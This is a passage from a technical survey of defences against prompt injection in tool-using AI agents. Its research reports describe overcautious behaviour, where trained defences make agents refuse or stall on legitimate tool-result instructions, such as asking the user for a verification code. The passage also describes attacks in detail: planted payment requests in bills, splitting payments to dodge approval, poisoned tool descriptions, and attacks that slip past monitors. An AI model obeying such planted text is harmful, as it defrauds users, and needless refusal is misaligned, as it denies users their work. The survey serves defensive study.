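Human approval still makes sense for a few important actions. A platform manager in Vorwerck's account lets auto mode approve most of his agent's work, but not messages to other people. For the banking agent, the equivalent would be a prompt for each new payee or unusually large amount. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated policies of this kind, assuming that approvers became more likely to say yes after each prompt. Fewer prompts helped only if the remaining ones covered the actions that mattered. Under a policy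 that required approval only for amounts and new payees, 31% of attacks succeeded, mostly through actions that no longer needed approval. The exact figures depend on how quickly approvers are assumed to tire.

In the same simulation, an attacker could avoid the approval prompt for large payments by splitting a large payment into several small ones. This always worked when the policy applied only to individual payments, and never worked when it also limited the total over a period of time.

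## Hostile instructions in tool results: prompts, filters and training

Approval prompts and automated checks apply to actions the agent has already chosen. Developers can also try to stop the model earlier, before it follows instructions planted in a tool result, by changing the prompt, filtering the result or training the model.

### Marking untrusted text and repeating the request

The cheapest defences change only the text that the model receives. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, introduced a method that alters outside text so that the model can tell it apart from the developer's instructions. The developer also tells the model never to obey anything in the altered text. Spotlighting has three versions:

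- Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the outside text.
- Datamarking puts a symbol between all the words, so that every part of the text carries the mark.
- Encoding rewrites the text in a code such as base64, which the model has to decode as it works.

Hines and colleagues tested these on 1,000 documents, each with a planted instruction to reply with a particular keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents with no defence, 50% to 60% of the attacks succeeded. Delimiting roughly halved that rate, datamarking cut it to 3.1% and encoding cut it to zero. Datamarking didn't lower the model's scores on four ordinary language benchmarks. Encoding greatly lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores, although GPT-4 performed well with it on most tasks.

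These results are dated, since the models are from 2023 and had no tools to use. Hines and colleagues' advice against delimiting still matters for reading newer results. They recommend against it because more effective versions of spotlighting are also easy to use. They separately warn that an attacker who learns the delimiting symbols could insert their own.

Sandwiching repeats the user's request after each tool result, so that the request is the last thing the model reads. It needs no training and leaves the tool result unchanged, but it can interfere with ordinary work. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a benchmark of multi-turn conversations that require tool calls. With no attack present, sandwiching lowered the success rate of Google's Gemma 4 12B from 57% to 33%. One possible reason is that the reminder keeps repeating the original request after the user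 has moved on.

### Filters and sanitisers

A filter is separate software that checks each tool result before the agent's model reads it. Many filters are small language models trained on examples of attacks and harmless text. Meta's PromptGuard 2 has 86 million parameters, so it adds little computation to an agent whose own model has billions. The security company ProtectAI has released two similar classifiers.

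These classifiers often flag harmless text because it contains a single word such as "ignore". To counter this, the training data for PIGuard, first released as InjecGuard, includes added harmless examples containing such words. Its developers also created NotInject, the set of 339 harmless texts that Hashmi et al. used to measure false alarms.

Hashmi and colleagues also tested five public classifiers, including both of ProtectAI's, with alarm thresholds set to keep false alarms on NotInject rare. None detected any of the 1,272 attacks in an NVIDIA collection of instructions planted in tool results, and ProtectAI's newer classifier still flagged 13 of NotInject's 339 harmless texts. GPT-4.1 mini, a general-purpose model prompted to judge the same texts, caught 75% of the attacks and flagged 5 harmless texts, but this approach requires a call to a large model for every tool result.

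The strict thresholds partly explain the zeros. The version of Hashmi et al.'s own detector with a strict threshold caught 2% of the NVIDIA attacks and flagged 2% of the harmless texts, while the version with a lenient threshold caught every attack but flagged 28% of the harmless texts. The study measured only detection, so it doesn't show how well an agent would work with any of these filters.

The agent's usefulness also depends on what happens after a filter flags a tool result. If the filter withholds the whole result, it removes the attack, but an agent paying a bill can no longer read the bill. Sanitisers try to delete only the planted passage and pass on the rest. PromptArmor asks a general-purpose model to find the passage, while DataFilter uses a model trained for the job. A sanitiser can still leave some of the attack in place or delete something the agent needs.

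### Training a model to rank its instructions

Developers can also train the agent's model to resist hostile instructions. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) introduced an early form of OpenAI's ranking of roles, with tool results at the bottom, and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow it. To create examples of indirect injection, they took records of a model browsing the web and had a second model, trained as an attacker, insert instructions into the search results. They then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer as it would have without the inserted text.

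The trained model resisted planted instructions better, including those in results from tools that were not part of its training. Its scores on general language benchmarks stayed about the same, but it refused harmless requests more often in two tests where the requests were designed to resemble attacks. Wallace and colleagues didn't measure how many tasks an agent could complete. The results are also dated, although OpenAI still uses the hierarchy.

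Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the ranking as a formal rule. Let *C<sub>i</sub>* be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions at level *i*, with level 1 the highest, and let *B<sub>i</sub>* be the set still allowed after level *i*. At the start, every response is allowed. Then, for each level in turn:

*B<sub>i</sub>* = *B<sub>i−1</sub>* ∩ *C<sub>i</sub>* if at least one response is in both sets; otherwise *B<sub>i</sub>* = *B<sub>i−1</sub>*

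The model follows a lower-ranking instruction only if doing so doesn't break a higher-ranking one. Taken literally, this rule permits some attacks. If a bill contains an instruction to make a second payment, the agent can make both payments without contradicting the user, who never said to make only one. Wallace and colleagues avoid this problem by having the model also ignore instructions that are merely unrelated to the task.

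Guo and colleagues trained a model on tasks with simple rules that a program can check, such as including a certain word in the answer. An attacker model wrote a message that conflicted with the rule, tried it on the model being trained, and revised it. Other tasks contained harmless requests that looked forbidden, so the model couldn't score well by refusing everything.

This raised GPT-5 Mini's average score on 16 tests of resistance from 84.1% to 94.1%, and the model reached the top score on an internal test of fixed injections against agents. It did as well as before on difficult science questions, but its chat answers beat those of an older OpenAI model 66% of the time, down from 71%, and its score for users' preferences also fell.

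### Separate channels and preference training

In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) tried to give language models the separation of commands and data that protects databases. The application sends the request and the data separately. Ordinary software then joins them with reserved markers and deletes any copies of those markers from the data, so an outsider can't forge the boundary. The model still reads everything as one sequence, so it has to learn to ignore instructions in the data. About half of the training examples had an extra instruction in the data, and the correct answer ignored it.

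Chen and colleagues tested StruQ on Llama 7B and Mistral 7B with 208 short text tasks. The most successful handwritten attack, which imitated the end of the first task and the start of a new one, worked 96% of the time on each undefended model and never on the defended ones. Attacks that a program optimised for each task were harder to stop. The strongest succeeded 58% of the time against the defended Llama, compared with 97% against the undefended version. StruQ didn't noticeably change the quality of Llama's ordinary answers, but Mistral's fell by about one point.

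Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, argue that StruQ leaves too much unsaid in training, because the model sees the right answer but never the wrong one. SecAlign shows it both. Each example has an input *x* with a planted instruction, a preferred answer *y<sub>w</sub>* to the user's request and a rejected answer *y<sub>l</sub>* to the planted instruction. Training then minimises this loss:

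−log *σ*(*β* [log (*π*(*y<sub>w</sub>*|*x*) / *π*<sub>ref</sub>(*y<sub>w</sub>*|*x*)) − log (*π*(*y<sub>l</sub>*|*x*) / *π*<sub>ref</sub>(*y<sub>l</sub>*|*x*))])

Here *π* is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and *π*<sub>ref</sub> is the probability that the original model gives it. The function *σ* converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *β* is a constant that sets the scale. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

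On Llama 3 8B, the strongest optimised attack succeeded 97% of the time with no defence, 45% with StruQ and 8% with SecAlign. SecAlign didn't reduce the quality of the model's ordinary answers. But the StruQ and SecAlign experiments, both from 2024, used single questions and answers, and neither measured how well an agent completes its tasks when it isn't under attack.

SecAlign did very badly when *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Llama 3.3 70B and tested it on AgentDojo. Attack success fell from 14.7% to zero, but clean utility, the share of tasks completed when there is no attack, fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. SecAlign's training always put the planted instruction at the end of the input, so the model had learned to ignore whichever instruction came last. At the start of an agent's task, the last instruction is the user's request, and in one example the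 agent gave an empty response to it.

Meta-SecAlign makes two changes: it puts about half of the planted instructions at the beginning of the data, and it uses answers written by the original model instead of answers from an older one. With both changes, Llama's clean utility on AgentDojo was 84.5% and attack success was 1.9%. The undefended Llama often got stuck in loops or failed to produce a usable tool call. The training happened to fix this, for reasons Chen and colleagues couldn't identify, so the utility score doesn't mean that the defence makes agents more capable. The results for Qwen3.6-27B are more typical, with attack success falling from 26.7% to 2.2% and clean utility from 89.7% to 87.6%.

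### "Please log in first"

All of these defences depend on hostile text differing from legitimate text in form or position. Filters check for wording typical of attacks. Delimiters, StruQ and SecAlign rely mainly on position, treating anything in a tool result as data rather than instructions.

Suppose a user gives an agent access to their account with a shop and asks it to buy printer ink. The checkout page says "please log in first". An outsider wrote this instruction, it arrived in a tool result, and the user never mentioned logging in. The agent should still follow it, because it can't buy the ink otherwise. But a fraudulent copy of the shop could display the same instruction, so the agent has to know whose site it is on and whether logging in there serves the user's request.

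An agent that strictly followed the rule for delimited text would stop at the checkout. A filter would probably let the sentence through on both the real page and the fraudulent one. Repeating the request should do little harm here, because logging in helps to fulfil it. Wallace and colleagues recognise that a model should follow some outside instructions, such as a "click here" link to a sports score. But they trained their model to ignore every instruction in a tool result, which they list as something to improve.

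Dhouib and colleagues found that trained models fail this way. In one task, the user wanted to change an account password, and the tool emailed a verification code to an inbox the agent could read. The original Gemma model read the code and finished the job. After SecAlign-style training, the model asked the user for the code, even though it had been told to complete the task without help.

This was one of seven such tasks with no attack present. The original model completed all seven, the model with SecAlign-style training failed four, and a model trained only to imitate correct answers failed all seven. Dhouib and colleagues chose the tasks to illustrate the problem, so these figures don't show how often it occurs in practice.

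Meta-SecAlign also requires the application to label each part of the input correctly as trusted or untrusted. Chen and colleagues say it can't protect an agent that has to work out for itself which text to follow. For instance, if a user asked an agent to do whatever a landlord's notice requires, the agent would have to follow instructions in an untrusted document.

### Self-distillation in RAISED

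Dhouib and colleagues designed RAISED, published in October 2026, to teach resistance without this reluctance to act on tool results. In self-distillation, a model learns to reproduce its own earlier behaviour. The training has four steps:

1. A frozen copy of the model invents tasks with working tools. In many of them, a tool result reveals a step that the agent has to take.
2. The frozen copy attempts each task, and software keeps the ones it completes.
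3. The frozen copy writes hostile instructions to insert into the tool results, without seeing the user's request.
4. A second copy learns to predict what the frozen copy did when no hostile instructions were present. About half of the second copy's inputs contain them.

The second copy matches the frozen copy's probabilities for each next token as well as its final choice of words. If *q<sub>i</sub>* is the frozen copy's distribution at position *i* and *p<sub>i</sub>* is the second copy's, the loss is

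Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *D*<sub>KL</sub>(*q<sub>i</sub>* ‖ *p<sub>i</sub>*)

where *D*<sub>KL</sub>, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. SecAlign's loss depends only on the gap between two answers, so it can fall even if the good answer becomes less likely. RAISED's loss penalises any such change. On 500 ordinary questions, the average divergence from the original model was 0.001 after self-distillation and 0.029 after preference training on the same data. Dhouib and colleagues don't claim to have shown that this drift causes agents to fail tasks.

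They also compared RAISED with four other defences on AgentDojo. SecAlign++ is their name for the Meta-SecAlign recipe, and the spotlighting row uses delimiters.

| Defence | Gemma 4 12B: clean utility | Gemma: utility under attack | Gemma: attack success | Qwen3.8-27B: clean utility | Qwen: utility under attack | Qwen: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 64.0% | 39.5% | 88.7% | 80.0% | 5.8% |
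| Sandwiching | 83.5% | 64.4% | 34.1% | 89.7% | 82.6% | 3.8% |
| Spotlighting | 80.4% | 55.8% | 43.9% | 89.7% | 85.4% | 0.9% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 84.5% | 42.9% | 16.1% | 88.7% | 58.6% | 2.7% |
| SecAlign++ | 77.3% | 74.8% | 1.1% | 88.7% | 84.2% | 1.9% |
| RAISED | 83.5% | 80.5% | 1.0% | 87.3% | 84.1% | 0.9% |

Delimiters stopped attacks on Qwen as well as RAISED did, with no measurable drawback, but they didn't help Gemma at all. Developers would therefore have to test a prompt on the model their agent uses. We also can't infer much about datamarking or encoding from the Gemma result, because Dhouib and colleagues tested only delimiters, the version of spotlighting that Hines and colleagues advise against.

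PromptGuard 2 didn't change clean utility for either model, but under attack the agents completed 21 percentage points fewer of their tasks than with no defence. Testing only clean utility would miss this harm. In this test, the filter replaced a flagged tool result with a short notice, so the agent also lost the information it needed. For Qwen, the drop in completed tasks was large compared with the benefit, a 3-point reduction in attack success.

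On Gemma, RAISED and SecAlign++ stopped attacks about equally well, but the model completed roughly six more of the 97 user tasks with RAISED when there was no attack. The gap was wider on open-ended tasks. On Qwen, SecAlign++ did slightly better than RAISED when there was no attack.

The comparison may also depend on how long Dhouib and colleagues trained SecAlign++. They used about 5,000 examples, far fewer than the original recipe used and half as many as RAISED used. With twice the training, attack success on a third model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, dropped from 4.0% to 0.7%, close to RAISED's 0.5%. But the model's score on a test of short programming problems fell from 65% to 13%, while RAISED kept it at 66%.

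Much of RAISED's advantage seems to come from its training tasks rather than from self-distillation. When Dhouib and colleagues applied preference training to the same self-generated tasks, Gemma's clean utility was 82.2%, only about a point below RAISED's. When they kept self-distillation but stopped steering the generator towards tasks with legitimate guidance in the tool results, clean utility fell to 80.8%. A developer who prefers SecAlign's method could therefore get much of the benefit by adding examples in which the agent has to act on what a tool returns.

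RAISED trains the second copy to behave like the original, so the copy also learns the original's mistakes, including any dangerous actions the original takes when nobody is attacking.

### The case for these defences

Most of these defences take little computation to run. Spotlighting and sandwiching need only a few lines of code, and a trained model needs no extra computation after training. Training requires access to the model's weights, so a company that rents a closed model depends on the provider to do it. But Meta-SecAlign's weights are public, and OpenAI has released the IH-Challenge training data.

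They also don't require anyone to decide in advance which actions each task may involve. This helps developers of general assistants, who can't write a policy for every request users might make. Meta-SecAlign was trained only on general question-and-answer examples, yet its resistance carried over to agents that call tools and browse the web.

Training a model to resist hostile instructions also preserves more of the agent's work than a filter that discards whole tool results, as the table shows. It can even help the model handle harmless text that looks like an instruction. When Chen and colleagues asked models to rephrase commands without carrying them out, the undefended Llama did so correctly 20% of the time and the Meta-SecAlign version 79%.

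The low attack success rates on AgentDojo were all measured with fixed attack texts, and Chen and colleagues say that Meta-SecAlign remains vulnerable to attackers who adapt. None of these defences would probably stop a forged invoice, which can deceive an agent without planted instructions.

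## Hostile instructions in tool results: restricting which actions can follow

Filters and training are meant to stop the model from obeying planted instructions. Other defences limit what the model can do next, in case it obeys the instructions anyway. Software outside the model enforces most of these limits, so fooling the model isn't enough for an attack to succeed.

Suppose a user asks the banking agent to pay a bill in a text file, and the file also contains an attacker's request to pay a different account. The attacker's payment is hard to refuse because it resembles the one the user wants. Both use `send_money`, and both account numbers come from the same file. If the attacker had asked the agent to email them the user's transactions, the software could refuse simply because paying a bill doesn't involve email.

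### Tool filtering

In tool filtering, a model reads the user's request before the agent starts and lists the tools the task needs. Software then removes all the others. For the bill, the list should contain `read_file` and `send_money`. Without an email tool, the agent can't email the transactions, but it can still pay the attacker because the filter doesn't check the arguments of a call.

In *ToolFence*, Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) counted how often this gap matters in AgentDojo. In 85 of the 629 attack cases, including 42 of the 144 banking cases, the attacker needs only tools that the user's task also needs. Even a perfectly accurate tool list can't stop these attacks. Filtering can also remove tools the agent needs if the request doesn't reveal what they are, for example when a user asks it to do everything on a to-do list.

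### Progent's rules on arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) adds rules about the arguments in tool calls. A rule might allow `read_file` only for the bill's file name, or `send_money` only to one account. Software compares every call with the rules and blocks any that no rule allows. The agent then gets an error message and can carry on with the user's task.

A model writes the first rules from the user's request alone, so planted text can't influence them. But the request doesn't name the payee. Once the agent has read the bill, the model can propose new rules, and by then it has read the attacker's text too. Progent therefore passes each proposal to an SMT solver, a program that can check a logical statement about every possible tool call. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that the current rules allow and *A*(*P′*) is the set that the proposed rules allow, the change takes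 effect automatically only if

*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

Any change that would allow a new call needs approval, from a person or from a setting chosen in advance.

This prevents a fooled model from quietly allowing the agent to send email, but the payment is harder to protect. If the first rules allow payments to any account, a fooled model can propose allowing payments only to the attacker's account, and the solver would accept this because it makes the rules stricter. If the first rules allow no payments, allowing payments to the attacker's account needs approval, but so does allowing them to the genuine payee's. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises a similar concern, that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules and that hostile tool results may lead to looser ones.

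Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo while automatically approving every change, which is the least safe setting. Progent still cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before.

### DRIFT's plan and validator

In DRIFT, which Li, Liu and colleagues introduced in 2025, a model first uses the user's request to write a plan containing the expected sequence of tool calls and a checklist of argument values. A validator compares the agent's calls with the plan as the agent works. If they differ, a language model judges whether the new action fits what the user wanted. Another component looks for instructions in tool results that conflict with the request and removes them from the agent's memory.

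The plan for the bill would be `read_file`, then `send_money`. The validator could refuse to send an email, because that isn't in the plan. But the payee isn't known when the plan is made, so the plan has to leave that value open or contain a guess.

Guessing can do harm even without an attack. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the user asked the agent to summarise a document and email the summary to Lily. DRIFT's checklist contained an invented address for her. When the agent found her real address in an email and tried to use it, DRIFT blocked it, and the agent sent the summary to the invented address.

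If the checklist does not specify the payee, DRIFT depends on a language model to detect the planted request, and an attacker can rewrite the request until the model fails to detect it. In the AutoDojo tests by Ma and colleagues, revised attacks succeeded against DRIFT more than twice as often as fixed ones.

### CaMeL: a program that planted text can't change

In CaMeL, the model that decides what to do never reads the bill. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced this design in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It uses two models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs a program line by line. For the bill, the program would look roughly like this:

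```
bill = read_file("bill.txt")
payment = extract(bill, "payee", "amount")
send_money(payment.payee, payment.amount)
```

The task then goes through five steps:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes the program.
2. The interpreter runs the first line and stores the text of the bill, without showing it to the privileged model.
3. For the second line, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only fill in the payee and the amount.
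4. The interpreter labels each value with its origin and with who may read it. The payee and amount both come from the bill, and any value calculated from them gets the same label.
5. Before running `send_money`, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy for that tool. It makes the payment only if the policy allows it.

Information-flow control tracks where data came from and refuses actions that data from that source isn't allowed to influence. Combined with the fixed program, it gives a strong guarantee. Nothing written in the bill, however persuasive, can add a line to the program, so the agent will never email the user's transactions. An untrusted value also can't reach an argument if the policy forbids it.

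The guarantee doesn't ensure that the money goes to the right payee, though. The planted request can cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's account as the payee, and the interpreter records only that this number came from the bill. If the policy accepts payees from the bill, CaMeL pays the attacker. A policy that accepts only payees named by the user blocks that payment, but it also blocks payment to the genuine payee.

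False content gets through in the same way. CaMeL can't detect a forged invoice, and a summary of a misleading document may be misleading too. CaMeL also can't correct a wrong policy or a program based on a misreading of the request. Private data can leak through the program's visible behaviour, for instance if the number of web requests it makes depends on a secret value.

In the original AgentDojo experiment, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its guarantee in force, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, as Aljumaily and colleagues note. Later tests found a much larger loss. Xiong, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *SecureGARD*, ran four of these defences on AgentDojo with two models:

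| Defence | GPT-4o-mini: clean utility | GPT-4o-mini: attack success | Qwen3.8-Flash: clean utility | Qwen3.8-Flash: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 27.3% | 87.3% | 2.8% |
| Tool filtering | 59.5% | 9.0% | 53.1% | 0.8% |
| Progent | 45.3% | 10.3% | 67.3% | 2.5% |
| DRIFT | 57.3% | 2.3% | 65.7% | 0.4% |
| CaMeL | 30.3% | 0.7% | 29.1% | 0.0% |

Li, Cao and Xiao also found a large drop with Qwen3-max, from 66% to 43%. The choice of model may explain some of the difference, because CaMeL needs a model that can write a correct program before seeing any data. General weakness in the model can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen3.8-Flash completed 87% of the tasks without a defence. Both teams were also comparing CaMeL with their own systems, so they had less reason to make it perform well. Developers shouldn't assume a loss of only 7 points without testing CaMeL on their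 own model and tasks.

The GPT-4o-mini results suggest that DRIFT offers the best compromise of the four, at least against fixed attacks. The Qwen results provide little evidence about security, because few attacks succeeded even without a defence.

### ROPE's checks on where a value came from

ROPE lets the agent choose its own steps and read whatever it needs. It checks only sensitive arguments, such as the payee of a transfer, at the moment the agent tries to use them. Three origins can count as trusted:

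- the user's request and account identity
- content from an authenticated source that the user named, such as an email from a verified address
- protected fields in the user's own records, such as past payments

Before the task starts, a model called the router reads the request and chooses a rule for each sensitive argument. One rule accepts only values from the request, for example, while another also accepts values from the user's records. Software then labels each tool result as it arrives, using the platform's information about who wrote it and ignoring what the text claims. Let *x<sub>p</sub>* be the value the agent wants to use for argument *p* of tool *f*, let *π*(*f*, *p*) be the rule for that argument, and let Adm be the set of values a rule currently accepts. The call runs only if

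*x<sub>p</sub>* ∈ Adm(*π*(*f*, *p*)) for every sensitive argument *p*

The rules stay fixed during the task, but the set of accepted values can grow as the agent reads more trusted text. A value has to match an accepted one in full, so an address that merely contains a trusted name doesn't pass.

Ma and colleagues prove that if the rule for a tool-call argument requires a trusted origin, the argument never receives a value found only in text that an attacker could have written. They also prove that rewording the planted text can't change ROPE's decision about a given value, though it can change which calls the agent attempts. Both proofs assume that the platform's labels are correct. The first also assumes that developers have listed every sensitive argument and that the agent can't write untrusted data into the trusted records.

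ROPE rejects the attacker's account in the bill. It also rejects the genuine one, even if the user named the file, because a text file is a single block that anyone might have edited. In one test with no attack, an agent visited an electricity company's website, downloaded the bill and tried to pay it. ROPE blocked the payment because the account number appeared nowhere else. If the user had paid the company before, a rule that accepts past payees could have allowed the payment.

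ROPE most often stopped legitimate work by refusing a value because it appeared only in text that an outsider could have written. It did this in 83 of 411 harmless runs, about a fifth. In all, 215 of the harmless runs failed, but most of those failures involved no refusal by ROPE.

In its tests with fixed attack texts, 51 attacks succeeded. In 23, the harm was in the agent's reply to the user, such as a recommendation for the attacker's hotel, so there was no tool call to check. Another 21 put harmful content into a permitted message, such as a phishing link sent to a colleague the user had named. In the other 7, the user had relied entirely on text that an attacker could edit for a sensitive value. None of these attacks contradicts the first proof, which covers only arguments whose rule requires a trusted origin.

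### Why a recipient is harder to protect than a tool

Software can decide from the user's request alone to allow `send_money`. But the account number is in the bill, so the software can only specify in advance where an acceptable value may come from.

ToolFence does this with permissions that a model writes from the user's request. For the bill, the permission would cover a single payment to a recipient that appears in the file the user named. If an attacker puts another account number in a message that the agent reads, ToolFence blocks a payment to that account, even though the tool and amount are correct.

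The planted request inside the bill is harder to stop. Both account numbers now come from the permitted file, so either would pass the check on origin, and the limit of one payment only stops the agent from paying both. ToolFence could therefore let the agent pay the attacker in a case where ROPE would block any payment. The defence needs another way to identify the right number, such as a record of past payments, a digital signature on the bill or a question to the user about the new payee.

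Li, Cao and Xiao removed the argument checks from ToolFence to measure their effect. On Agent Security Bench with Llama 3.3 70B, attack success rose from 5.1% to 24.0%, while utility under attack rose by less than a point. The flaws that Bhagwatkar and colleagues found in Agent Security Bench matter less here because both versions of ToolFence were tested on the same cases.

In another experiment, they tested 285 unauthorised calls against increasingly detailed permissions. Checking only the tool blocked 31 calls, and checking where the arguments came from blocked 23 more. Limits on when and how often the agent could use a permission blocked another 226. Those 226 are weak evidence about real attacks, because they had added timing and frequency violations to the data themselves. The remaining 5 calls passed every check, and all came from one banking task in which the attacker's account number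 came from a source the permissions allowed.

No attack succeeded against ToolFence on the full AgentDojo benchmark with any of the four models tested. With Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced the attack success rate from 21.2% to zero and clean utility from 66.3% to 64.3%.

### Treating the model as untrusted

Aljumaily and colleagues compared increasingly strict monitors on 13 tasks with 12 tools. They ran 156 attack episodes for each defence with each of two Qwen2.5 models, one with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 7 billion.

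| Defence | Attack success: 1.5B | Attack success: 7B | Harmless tasks completed: 1.5B | Harmless tasks completed: 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% | 50% | 99% |
| List of allowed tools | 42% | 67% | 78% | 99% |
| Simple argument checks | 10% | 21% | 73% | 100% |
| Stricter argument checks | 9% | 22% | 68% | 95% |
| Permissions specific to the task | 1.3% | 7.7% | 71% | 99% |
| Spotlighting and a detector, no monitor | 10% | 0% | 37% | 100% |

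With the strictest monitor in place, the models still requested the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of episodes. The monitor let through 14 attacks, all on one task, in which the agent had to write a status report and the attacker wanted the report to be false. The smaller model wrote a false report in 2 of its 12 episodes on this task, and the larger model did so in all 12. The monitor couldn't stop these attacks because writing the report was part of the task.

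The monitor also prevented mistakes. Without a monitor, the smaller model took unauthorised actions in 40% of its harmless runs. The strictest monitor blocked these actions, which raised the share of harmless tasks completed from 50% to 71%.

The strictest monitor's permissions exactly matched the judge's list of authorised actions, so the low rates show only what a monitor can do with a perfect policy. Spotlighting and a detector did better than the monitor on the larger model, but the experiment used fixed attack texts. Nobody can list in advance which new texts a detector will miss, whereas someone who reads the monitor's permissions can see that it will allow a false report.

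Aljumaily and colleagues also simulated a model that an attacker controls completely. The strictest monitor allowed an unauthorised action in 23% of those episodes, but never a severe one, such as changing a machine's settings. Adding human approval for actions taken after the agent had read untrusted text reduced the rate to 9%. Human approval without a monitor failed every time, because the attacker kept asking until the reviewer missed something. The monitors in the simulation were working code, but the results for human approval depend on assumptions about how reviewers behave.

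### Who writes the policies?

All of these defences except tool filtering need fairly detailed rules, and a general assistant gets too many kinds of request for a person to write rules for each. The alternatives are to have a model write the rules, to learn them from past runs, or to write one set for each tool and let a model adjust it.

Hand-written rules can work very well when the tasks are known in advance. On Agent Security Bench, Shi and colleagues blocked every attack with hand-written Progent rules, while rules written by a model let 3.9% through. The model had trouble telling malicious tools from legitimate ones because their names and descriptions were very similar, whereas a person could know which tools to trust.

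But hand-written rules can have gaps. Aljumaily and colleagues ran 33 variants of their attacks through their own monitors' code. The simple argument checks would have allowed 18 of them, the stricter checks 6 and the task-specific permissions 1. The difference between the simple and stricter checks didn't show up in the main experiment, because its attackers didn't vary the form of their arguments.

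Model-written rules need much less work. On AgentDojo, the initial rules that Progent generated from the request were enough to cut attack success from 39.9% to 2.5%. Attack success fell to zero when a person also reviewed these rules and every change that would allow new calls. Only 6% of changes needed such a review, so this might be practical for a bank, although approval fatigue could still make the reviews less effective. The results may also depend on the model. In Xiong and colleagues' comparison, which used GPT-4o-mini, 10.3% of attacks got past Progent.

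Rules written in advance, by a person or a model, can also omit a step that the task turns out to need. ToolFence sends such steps to a separate model for review. When Li, Cao and Xiao removed this review, utility under attack on Agent Security Bench fell from 44% to 36%, and attack success hardly changed. However, attacks that spread their instructions over several emails and files succeeded 29% of the time against ToolFence with Qwen3-max and 38% of the time with Llama 3.3 70B, partly because the reviewer approved permissions that were too broad.

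SecureGARD learns some of its rules from past runs. Xiong and colleagues extracted 24 rules from verified AgentDojo runs, covering what must be true before an action and what the action changes. For example, a rule might require the agent to have confirmed a recipient's address before sending a file. Software rejected any proposed rule that contradicted the existing ones or failed on separate validation tasks. With the learned rules, attack success on Agent Security Bench fell from 4.3% to zero, and clean utility fell from 36.5% to 34.8%.

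The learned rules probably weren't the main reason for SecureGARD's perfect security score on AgentDojo. SecureGARD also cleans tool results before the agent reads them, and it changed at least one result in 421 of 477 attacked runs. The agent tried to take an action that served the attacker in only 38 runs, and the rules blocked or delayed such an action in 13. Turning off the checks that use the learned rules raised attack success to 0.21%, or one run in 477. Turning off a fixed rule against changes unrelated to the user's goal raised it to 1.7%.

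ROPE combines fixed rules with a model's judgement. Ma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 use the tool descriptions to draft a default rule for each sensitive argument, then reviewed the rules once for each set of tools. The router can adjust these rules for each request. The researchers compared this arrangement with simpler ones on 60 AgentDyn tasks, using GPT-4o-mini as the agent.

| How ROPE chose its rules | Clean utility | Attack success |
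|---|---|---|
| Accept only values from the user's request | 18.3% | 0.0% |
| Accept any value the agent has come across | 35.0% | 30.6% |
| Default rules only | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Defaults adjusted by Claude Opus 4.8 | 36.7% | 0.3% |
| Defaults adjusted by one of three cheaper models | 20.0–23.3% | 1.6–5.8% |
| The same three models, only able to tighten the defaults | 15.0–18.3% | 0.0% |

With Opus as the router, the agent completed 22 of the 60 tasks, compared with 15 under the default rules, and almost no attacks succeeded. With cheaper routers, more attacks succeeded than under the default rules, and the agent completed slightly fewer tasks. Preventing these routers from loosening any rule stopped the attacks, but the agent then completed even fewer tasks. A developer who can't afford a strong model as the router would therefore do better to use the default rules unchanged.

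## Poisoned tools and tool descriptions: vetting before use

Rules about which tool calls an agent may make are less useful if the tools are malicious. A user who installs a stranger's tool is trusting both its code and the text that describes it to the model.

### How descriptions reach the model

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, is a widely used standard for connecting agents to outside tools. A developer offers tools through a program called a server, which runs on the user's computer or the developer's. The agent's software gets descriptions of the tools from each server, adds them to the model's input and sends any tool calls the model makes to the server, which runs the code. The public registry listed 21,643 servers in August 2026 (Kraishan, 2026, *Same Name, Different Server*).

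As Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, the model chooses tools and fills in their arguments from the descriptions alone, without seeing the code, and nothing in the protocol checks that the descriptions are accurate. In the protocol's specification, Anthropic advises treating descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but the protocol can't enforce this.

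A tool's description can influence the agent even if the agent never calls the tool, because the model reads all the descriptions before choosing each action. *Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to transfer $5,000 between two accounts. An attacker has changed the description of another installed tool, which makes account backups, so that it tells the agent to email the account details to an outside address before any transfer. The agent doesn't need a backup, but it may follow the instruction using its ordinary email tool.

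Defences against hostile tool results may not help against poisoned tool descriptions. *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents* (Song, Dai and Tao, 2026) notes that agents usually load descriptions as trusted context, alongside the developer's instructions.

### Three attacks and their defences

| Attack | What happens | Matching defence |
|---|---|---|
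| Misleading description | The description contains instructions for the model or false claims about the tool | Isolated planning, or comparing the description with the code |
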